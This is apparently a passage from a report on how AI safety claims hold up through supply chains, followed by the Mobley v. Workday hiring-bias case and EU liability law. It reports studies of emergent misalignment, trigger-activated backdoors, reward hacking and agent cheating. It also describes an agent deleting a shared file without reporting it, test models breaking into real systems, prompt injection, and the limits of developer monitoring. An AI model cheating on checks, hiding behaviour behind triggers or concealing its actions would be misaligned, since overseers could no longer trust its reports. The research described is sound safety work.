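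An OSV-style entry for the Claude fault would have listed "Sonnet 4", which would not have been enough because the model had that name before, during and after the fault. A useful entry would have to give the host, the dates and the share of requests affected. Even then, a customer could learn only the odds that a given answer was affected. To match the entry to a particular claim, the customer would still need the identifier and server details from the record.

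Publishing flaws can also help attackers, a risk software companies already face. LiteLLM now releases fixes for its most severe flaws privately first, because a public fix can show attackers how to exploit a flaw before everyone has installed the fix. A public entry describing a prompt that makes a model misbehave would carry the same risk. A company hosting the model could fix it before publishing the entry, but a developer could not fix copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

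## What a safety test of the base model says about the finished product

Records of each output help the insurer only after a claim has gone wrong. Before it signs the contract, the insurer will probably want some assurance that the model is safe. The easiest to get is the base model's safety report, which the platform vendor can attach to the sales material. The developer's tests may well be good, but the developer ran them on its own model in its own setting, and three other companies change something before the adjuster sees a summary.

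### What the developer can claim

A safety evaluation produces a finding of this form:

with these weights, prompts and tools, and under this monitoring, the model did X in *k* of *n* runs.

Suppose the developer had its base model summarise 1,000 documents and found that it misrepresented none of them. (This is a favourable example, because many safety tests concern rarer and worse things, such as help with weapons.) If the true rate of misrepresentation were *r*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be (1 − r)^1000, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.3%. So the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3% under the conditions of the test. The insurer uploads about 50,000 files a year, so even if its conditions matched those of the test, a perfect score would be compatible with about 150 bad summaries a year.

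A monitor may stop bad behaviour before it does harm when a product is in use. Monitoring also matters during a test, because bad behaviour has to be noticed to be counted, which is hard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to check for cheating in its tests, and treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some. NIST, the American standards agency, describes its figures as what its tool detected and makes no absolute claim about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when a model takes one.

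The table follows the invented result down the insurer's chain.

| Company | What it changes | What is left of the developer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | The weights, by fine-tuning | This model's parent rarely misrepresented documents |
| Summary vendor | Adds a prompt and a router | The parent of one of the models in use rarely did so, under other instructions |
| Platform vendor | Adds policy clauses and a 200-word limit | The same, on an easier task |
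| Insurer | Uses the summaries without checking each one | The same, while somebody was checking |

The last row is still useful because, other things being equal, a buyer should prefer a base model that passed to one that failed. How useful it is depends on how much each of these changes usually alters a model's behaviour, which researchers have measured for some of them.

### Harmless fine-tuning

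In the best-known early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues took two models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, and trained them further on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. This extra training was not aimed at the refusals. The researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after the training, and had GPT-4 score the answers. The share of answers with the worst possible score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

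A safety report on the original Llama would have been accurate for that model, but its figure would have been more than fifty times too low for the fine-tuned version.

These are old models, and a careful company can do better. Qi and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the loss of safety but didn't eliminate it. The test also measured refusals, and an adjuster who uploads medical files will rarely ask for anything a model should refuse. The result is still useful to the insurer because it shows that further training can change a safety property substantially without anyone intending it.

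Later work suggests that the layers interact. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues found that models kept more of their refusals if a company fine-tuned them without a safety prompt and then added one in use. In the insurer's chain, the model's refusals would depend on how the cloud company's training combined with the summary vendor's prompt, and neither company controls both.

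### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained a security hole without mentioning it. On eight questions unrelated to programming, chosen to bring out the effect, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. (A misaligned model is one that acts on aims its developers didn't intend.)

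In a control experiment, the training answers contained the same kind of insecure code, but the users asked for it openly, for a class on computer security. The model trained on this set behaved normally. Someone who reviewed only the answers in the two training sets would have had trouble telling which set was dangerous. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular marker appeared in the request, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test.

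The effect was weaker in most of the other models tested and less frequent on a larger set of questions chosen in advance. The training data was deliberately bad, whereas no vendor sets out to teach its model to plant security holes.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with material closer to the insurer's. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, among other things, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, even in some quite small models. OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the effect. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Anthropic research published in August found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave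 more seriously.

Nobody seems to have shown that the ordinary flaws in a commercial training set are enough to cause this. Suppose the cloud company had trained its model on old files from an insurer whose staff habitually overstated earlier complaints. The fine-tune would very probably learn to overstate them too. It is unclear whether it would learn anything worse, and nobody could tell from the base model's safety report. The cloud company could rerun the tests on its fine-tune, which costs much less than training it.

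### New prompts, tools and neighbours

Changing a model's instructions can change its behaviour even when its weights stay the same. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. With the basic prompt, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. With the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, they cheated in 8.5%.

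A few sentences in a vendor's prompt can cut the cheating rate by three-quarters. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. A vendor that has tuned its prompt on one model can't assume it will have the same effect on a replacement model.

The tools can also differ from the description, even in the developer's own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a setup mistake, it was online, and it got into other organisations' real systems. Those tests also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models, which is standard for such tests. The tested configuration was therefore less protected than the one customers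 get, so a test can also make the finished product look less safe than it is.

Some products keep changing without any vendor modifying them. One example is an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats it as a separate risk that agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. A test on the day of release covers an agent whose memory is still empty.

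*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on how AI components behave when combined. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, Vaid varied what each agent could see of its teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted.

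Catching the cheat helped, but 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents had no record to copy from, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

A developer that tested one agent at a time would have correctly reported a low rate, even though the rate in a team could have been many times higher. The insurer's summaries come from a single model working alone, so most of this doesn't apply to them yet. It would start to apply if the platform vendor showed the model, as examples of good work, earlier summaries that adjusters had accepted, and some of those contained shortcuts.

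### Two Gemini models in Gray Swan's tracker

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests of many companies' models. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

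| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Neon and Hydrogen figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the Gemini 3.8 Flash figure comes from Faisal. If a vendor quietly moved its product from Neon to Flash, it would still satisfy a contract that promised only "Google Gemini", because both are Google models called Gemini. If the product behaved as the models did in the test, its cheating rate would rise by a factor of about 7.9 (62.8 / 8.0).

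A router can have much the same effect without a full switch. If it sends a share *q* of requests to Flash and the rest to Neon, the overall rate is

0.080 × (1 − q) + 0.628 × q.

This doubles to 16% when *q* is about 15%. A vendor that used Flash only for overflow at busy times could reach that value of *q* without anyone deciding to change the model.

A model's average score may not predict how often it will cheat in a particular product. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, and the published figure is the average over the scenarios. A model would score 8% if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or if it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23. A model of the second kind would probably cheat in a product whose work resembled either of those two scenarios, but not in most others. Faisal reports that the data for each environment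 is public, so a buyer can check whether the cheating was spread out or concentrated.

The sample is also small. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Error of that size would not erase a gap as wide as the one between Neon and Flash, but it might change the order of models with similar scores.

The test also covers a different kind of work. Gray Swan's agents act on computer systems over many steps, whereas the insurer's model reads a file and writes 200 words. The insurer's model could still cheat in a small way. If the platform automatically sent back any summary with an empty "relevant to coverage" box, the model could pass the check by listing an old, healed knee injury there. The 25 scenarios may not resemble this, and the insurer can't check because Gray Swan keeps the test items private. Gray Swan has a good reason to do so, which is to stop developers from training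 on them, but it leaves the buyer with little more than a general description of the test.

A low score on one hazard also doesn't imply a low score on another. Gray Swan's tracker includes tests of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the model in a document it reads, such as a medical file from outside the company. Google's new models did best on these tests. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, 15 different attacks had a 2.3% chance of compromising Gemini 4 Argon and a 64.7% chance of compromising Kimi K3.1 Pro.

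Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Even so, its figures come from outside the companies that made the models, unlike most published safety data.

### How far assurance rests on the developer's monitoring

The most ambitious safety claims cover more than a single rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out an argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Roughly, it runs as follows:

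1. The models probably don't have strong abilities that they could use covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely to be present across all contexts.
4. If a model did try something harmful, Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop it or limit the damage.

Anthropic runs most of the safeguards internally: automated review of what its models do for its staff, code checks, isolated test environments and filters that block certain actions. Anthropic calls these "likely" to work against most of the routes to harm inside the company, but only "somewhat likely" to work against harm through customers' use, which it considers less probable to begin with.

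METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the models' training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

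Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An insurer that relied on the review would be relying on METR's reading of what Anthropic reported about its own monitoring.

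Outside scrutiny seems to improve that account. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three. While preparing transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reports finding no other cases as serious. A heading in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* indicates that the risk report also discusses an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" between February and August.

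METR's earlier reviews show that such conclusions depend closely on their conditions. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) assessed a claim about two named models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and about future models only within a stated scope. In its March review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said its conclusion held "in the presence of the security and monitoring safeguards" that Anthropic had described.

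Those safeguards don't cover a model running on somebody else's machines. The Pentagon's Claude Gov is the extreme case, since Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the risk scores. The limits on what the model can do, which are what persuaded METR, still apply wherever it runs. This is reassuring for now, but each new model can do more, and a vendor can also extend a model's abilities, as Cursor did when its training raised Kimi's coding scores.

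Anthropic's argument concerns catastrophes, so a model could meet every condition in it and still write "pre-existing knee condition" about a knee that healed in 2019.

### Safeguards that stay with the model

Some protection does reach the end of the chain, however. Refusal training is in the weights, and although fine-tuning can weaken it, a company can test for that and repair it. If the summary vendor called the developer's own endpoint, the developer's filters would apply to every request, whether or not anyone downstream knew about them. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that a company hosting an open-weight model for its staff or for others would want to know that the model had reasonable alignment built in by default, InternetUA reports. A safety test of the base model is useful for checking that default alignment.

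This protection mostly targets misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking, so it does little for the postal worker. The filters are part of the endpoint, so they can also disappear without notice if the vendor's router starts sending files to a company that runs the weights itself.

### Testing the finished product

The insurer can test the product it uses instead of relying on anyone else's assurances. The test would cover every prompt, filter and fine-tune in place, including any the insurer doesn't know about. It could take 300 old files and have an experienced adjuster compare each summary with the full text and count the serious errors. If the adjuster found none, the insurer could be 95% confident that the serious error rate was below 1%. That is a weaker figure than the developer's 0.3%, but it describes the finished product rather than the base model.

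Using real files also makes a test harder for the model to recognise, because an old claim uploaded in the normal way looks like any other claim. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and so may behave better in them.

The test result can soon go out of date. At ten minutes a file, the test takes 50 hours. With six parts that each change every 60 days on average (the invented figure used earlier), something in the chain changes about every ten days. Repeating the full test after every change would take about 1,800 hours a year, which is one person's full-time job, and the insurer would first have to learn of each change.

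Large changes take far fewer test runs to detect than small ones. If a product's cheating rate jumped from Neon's 8.0% to Flash's 62.8%, ten runs would usually reveal it, because Flash would cheat in four or more of them about 96% of the time, and Neon less than 1% of the time. To have a good chance of noticing a change from Neon to Hydrogen, which cheats in 18.6% of runs, the insurer would need about 160 runs before the change and 160 after it.

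A small check at regular intervals therefore makes more sense than a large one that is soon out of date. Suppose the March fine-tune mislabels 5% of files, and an adjuster spends about four hours each week checking the summaries of 25 new files. The chance that a week's sample contains no bad summary is 0.95^25, or 28%, so the adjuster would find the first one after 1.4 weeks on average. At 1,000 uploads a week, about 70 people's files would have bad summaries by then.

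## Mobley v. Workday: who answers for a rejected job applicant

According to his complaint, Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs from 2017 onwards at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and none of them hired him. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the case one of the first to challenge the use of AI in hiring. It also tests whether a vendor is legally responsible for a decision made in its customer's name.

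### What Mobley alleges

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes some of Mobley's applications. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He infers that Workday's software rejected him. The timing suggests that nobody at Unum read his application, but a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required certificate, would have produced a rejection just as fast.

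Mobley's main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. He has to show the disadvantage, identify the practice, and show that the practice caused the disadvantage.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

Workday replied that it only sells software and that the discrimination laws bind employers. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024, but in July Judge Rita Lin let most of an amended version proceed. The federal laws on race, age and disability define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if its customers hand over a job that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program does that job.

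But she said that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers that don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what the tool did. If the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable for the deliberate discrimination. Lin wrote that the word "agent" exists to close this gap.

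Lin dismissed the rest, ruling that Workday was not an employment agency because it doesn't find candidates for employers, and that Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. A judge at this stage assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling means only that Workday could be liable if Mobley proves them.

### Who belongs in the case

In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the court let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. The group covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advert and reports a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and a "low" could put an applicant in the group.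 Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, though many never went through an AI feature.

This was another provisional step. The test was lenient, and the only direct consequence was that people received a notice.

According to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*, Workday bought the screening software company HiredScore in April 2024, more than a year after Mobley sued. Workday argued that HiredScore's features ran on a separate platform with different algorithms and did not belong in the case. Lin included them in July 2025. The People Space's *Workday ordered to reveal AI hiring clients* explains that she had defined the group by what the AI does, not by the product's brand. Under such a definition, a vendor gains nothing by renaming a component, as Cursor did with Kimi, or by replacing it with one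 it has bought.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) required Workday to supply a list of customers that had switched on the AI features, since Workday could see which ones had. The list would not be "controlling", and the court would settle disputes about it. If the list proved incomplete, Workday would pay to have the affected applicants' eligibility checked again.

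### The position in late 2026

Lin has since decided several questions of law in the applicants' favour. HR Dive reported her ruling in March 2026 that the federal age law protects job applicants as well as employees. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have held that applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under that law, so a higher court may disagree with her. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) reports that she also allowed claims under California law, even from applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed, operated and controlled its tools from California.

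No court has found that a Workday feature disadvantaged anyone or caused any plaintiff's rejection, or that Workday in fact acted as any employer's agent.

On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse class status for the race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It points out that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer configures them. It argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

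One of Workday's arguments concerns the employers named in the plaintiffs' own statements. Of these, 112 had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, or about 18% against 82%. People who apply for many jobs could still have met a feature somewhere. Someone who applied to ten of these employers at random would have had a chance of

1 − 0.82^10 ≈ 0.86

of reaching at least one that had enabled a feature. (An employer may not have used the feature for that vacancy, so this is an upper estimate of the chance that AI scored the person.)

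Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applications fail anyway. Suppose that 5% of applications normally lead to an interview, and that a biased tool halves that rate for people over 40. Someone over 40 who sends 40 applications would then average one interview instead of two, and 39 rejections instead of 38. Applicants could not detect that difference from their own experience.

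Detecting age bias would require the ages and results of thousands of applicants, and the plaintiffs have had trouble getting them. On 29 May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The court found that Workday did not control the data because its standard contract makes each customer the owner of its own data, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). Workday had also tested Candidate Skills Match for bias at its lawyers' direction. The court held that the data, code and results of those tests were privileged, according to Houston Harbaugh, another law firm.

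Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but the contract and the privilege ruling partly explain why the ages are missing. The plaintiffs can ask the employers for data, though there are hundreds of employers and none is a defendant.

### Tracing one rejection

Little is public about whether outside companies supply models for Workday's features, so the following example is invented. A hotel group advertises for a payroll manager, and a 54-year-old woman uploads her CV to its application platform. The platform passes the CV to a screening feature from another company. The feature sends the text to a model supplier's endpoint, gets back a list of skills, compares it with the advert and calculates a score out of 100. The hotel's recruiter has set the platform to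 reject anyone below 60. The applicant scores 58, and the platform emails her a rejection that night.

A careful reader would have given her 65. The model failed to recognise a skill she had described with an older term, which lowered her score by 3 points. The feature marks down skills last used more than ten years ago, which lowered her score by another 4. The recruiter had recently raised the cut-off from 55 to 60 because so many people were applying.

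Undoing any one of these changes would have let her pass. She would have scored 61 with a better model, or 62 without the rule about old skills, and her 58 would have cleared the previous cut-off. So each of the three companies caused the rejection, in the usual sense that she would have passed without its contribution. Each can also truthfully tell her that she would have passed if another company had acted differently.

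If the errors had been larger, this test could show that no single company's contribution made the difference, even though the software treated her worse. If the model had taken 8 points off her score and the feature 9, she would have scored 48. Correcting only the model would raise her score to 56, and correcting only the feature would raise it to 57, both below the cut-off of 60. Restoring only the old cut-off would not help either, because 48 is below that too. Courts have other tests of causation for such cases, but somebody still has to find out how many points each part took off.

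| Company | Its part in the rejection | What it could have changed | What it could have foreseen | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel group (the employer) | Raised the cut-off | The cut-off, or whether to use the feature at all | Little, from its own few hundred applicants | Its recruiters' time |
| Platform vendor | Delivered the score and the rejection | Whether any customer gets the feature | A pattern across customers, if its contracts let it look | Subscription fees |
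| Maker of the screening feature | Marked down old skills | The scoring formula | The effect on older people, by testing scores by age | Part of those fees |
| Model supplier | Missed a skill | The model | Weakness with older terms, but not this use of it | A tiny fee per CV |

The tests point to different companies. The hotel had the most control over this rejection, since its recruiter could have changed it with one setting. The platform vendor had the most control over rejections of this kind, because it could withdraw the feature everywhere. Foresight is a strong argument for holding the vendor responsible, because each employer saw only one or two applications from Mobley and had no reason to notice anything odd. If there was a pattern across his more than 100 applications, Workday was the only company whose platform had handled them all.

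Profit is often a reason to make a company pay for harm its business causes, but it is a poor guide to fault here. The model supplier made one of the mistakes, though it may have earned less than a cent from this CV.

### Many hands and the nearest human

In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands". He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. He wanted to judge each person by what that person contributed, knew and could have done, because blaming whoever is at the top ignores what the others did, and blaming the whole organisation lets every individual off. He accepted ignorance as an excuse only if the person had no duty to find out. By that standard, the hotel would have a partial excuse for not knowing about the ten-year rule, but a weaker one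 for never asking how the scoring worked.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She identified three other habits that made it worse: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and claiming ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. Workday's contract concerns ownership of data rather than software. It says customers own their data, and this too has made the software's effects harder to prove.

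When many people share responsibility, one of them can also end up with the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, the nearest human operator took the blame, which protected the technology's reputation. The officers who reviewed targets before the Minab strike could be blamed in the same way.

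In its November filings, Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. This is a good argument if they read every application and treated the score as one opinion among several. But if they opened only files marked "strong", it blames them for decisions that the feature had in effect already made. How recruiters worked probably varied between employers, which is Workday's reason for wanting a separate trial for each job.

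The idea can excuse too much, though. The hotel's recruiter chose to raise the cut-off and knew the platform would reject people without anyone reading their applications. She had more freedom than an adjuster who has a few minutes to read a 60-page file.

### Whether the law assumes too much control

In April 2026, Sharma and Molamohammadi argued in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that employment law wrongly assumes the employer controls hiring from end to end, when employers now use tools they did not develop, built on models they did not train, with algorithms they can't inspect. They reviewed academic literature from three databases, along with policy and industry reports, and analysed the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144, but did not test any hiring systems.

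Their central point is that separate checks can miss a bias in the whole. American guidelines use a "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose that older applicants get through each of three stages (the CV parser, the ranking and the employer's cut-off) at 90% of the younger applicants' rate. Each stage passes the rule. But the ratios multiply:

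0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

so the whole process fails it. Each company could truthfully report a clean audit.

New York's law places all its duties on employers, and vendors can refuse to take part in the audits it requires by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research which found that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. (Some of the others may have decided that the law did not cover their tools.)

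Sharma and Molamohammadi also argue that even if every company cooperated fully, none could see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too strong, because companies that cooperated fully could give one auditor access to everything. The two themselves recommend audits of the complete system and logs of the version used for each screening decision. The main obstacle is that nobody makes the companies cooperate.

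Lin's agency ruling shows that decades-old employment statutes can apply to a vendor that has taken over part of an employer's job. But her reasoning may not extend beyond the platform vendor. The hotel delegated screening to the platform, and perhaps to the feature, but it delegated nothing to a model supplier it had never heard of. A model that only turns CVs into lists of skills also looks rather like the spreadsheet in Lin's example.

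### The case for making the employer answer in full

The opposing view is that the employer should answer for everything the product does, because it chose the product and relied on it. The applicant knows only the employer, and shouldn't have to investigate four companies before complaining. The employer can refuse to buy a tool that comes without records, negotiate compensation from the vendor, or take out insurance. And if it could reduce its liability by blaming its suppliers, it would have less reason to ask questions before buying.

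Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

These are good reasons to always hold the employer responsible, but weaker reasons to excuse the vendor. In Lin's hypothetical, if the law excuses the vendor, the company that knew about the discrimination escapes liability, while the employers did not know enough to be liable for intentional discrimination. Workday has more than 11,500 customers. If liability fell only on them, each would have to check the same features separately, using far less data than Workday could assemble, and a small employer has little power to demand better terms.

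### Sharing liability

Under joint liability, the applicant could collect the full amount from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide it among themselves. She would not have to work out how many points each one took off. But joint liability applies only to companies that are already liable. If a law made every supplier in the chain liable without proof of fault, the supplier of a model that had worked perfectly would have to pay for the hotel's cut-off. That supplier might well respond by banning the use of its model in hiring.

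Nissenbaum favoured strict liability for defective consumer software, under which victims don't have to prove carelessness. Disparate impact already comes close to this, since Mobley doesn't have to show that Workday was careless or meant harm. His difficulty is proving causation, which he would also have to prove under strict liability.

Since 1991, the US federal law on race and sex discrimination at work has let plaintiffs challenge an entire selection process as one practice if they show that its elements can't be separated for analysis. Congress did not add that rule to the age discrimination law, the basis for the 15,000-person group's claims. Lin has so far treated Workday's "AI recommendation system" as a single practice. Workday challenges that treatment with its argument about three features from two companies.

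Contracts can settle some questions in advance. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend terms that specify who corrects which kind of bias, how quickly, and who pays when the harm comes from an interaction between components. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and the hotel has one only with the platform vendor. Vendors also commonly cap their liability. To use invented figures, if the hotel pays $100,000 a year and the vendor's cap is one year's fees, the hotel would have to pay 98% of a $5 million judgment. A vendor's promise to pay for faults in its own component is also worth very little if nobody can show which component failed.

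Money is also only one kind of remedy. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The payroll manager might most want the hotel to reconsider her application, which only the hotel can do. Other older applicants need the maker of the screening feature to change the formula. A judgment against the model supplier alone would not make either of these happen.

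It would probably work best to make the employer and the platform vendor jointly liable to the applicant, and let them recover money from upstream suppliers whose faults they can prove. Reed and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for financial firms, but they would have regulators assign the upstream suppliers' shares. The employer and vendor would then bear the loss when records are missing, and they are the two companies best placed to demand those records.

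### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Court of Justice had already used reasoning much like Lin's in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores lenders used to decide on loans. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relied heavily on the score. Otherwise the lender would have to explain a score whose workings it didn't know.

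The AI Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates among its high-risk uses. It places most duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 25 moves those duties to a platform vendor that puts its own brand on somebody else's high-risk screening feature, or to anyone who substantially modifies such a system. An employer can also become a provider if it uses a general-purpose chatbot to sort CVs.

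Article 25 also requires the provider and any company that supplies it with a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to meet its duties. The hotel's platform vendor could use this requirement to get information from a model supplier. But the article protects trade secrets and does not govern compensation.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and tell applicants about its use. They must also keep the automatic logs that they control for at least six months, but in a hosted product the vendor probably holds most of the logs. Six months is also short for a lawsuit like Mobley's, whose age claim covers applicants going back to September 2020, more than two years before he sued.

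None of this applies to hiring software yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery.

Once the duties apply, regulators will be able to fine a provider for missing documentation or a deployer for missing logs without knowing which component rejected the payroll manager, but she would receive none of the money. If each company had met its own duties but their combined software still put older people at a disadvantage, there might be no breach to punish.

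### The Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive does provide compensation, and it deals with unidentified components better than the AI Act does. It covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for it as a whole, so the injured person doesn't have to identify the faulty component.

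A component's maker is also liable if its part was defective and made the whole product defective, provided the main manufacturer integrated the part or agreed to its inclusion. If both are liable, the claimant can recover full damages from either. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

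Those rules help the claimant more than the manufacturer. If nobody can tell which component failed, the manufacturer pays and has no basis for recovering the money from a supplier. A component maker is also not liable if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the manufacturer's instructions. So when sound components combine badly, the company that combined them bears the loss, which seems right.

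But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. Its preamble says that discrimination alone does not trigger liability. The payroll manager therefore could not use these rules, though a patient injured by faulty software could. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

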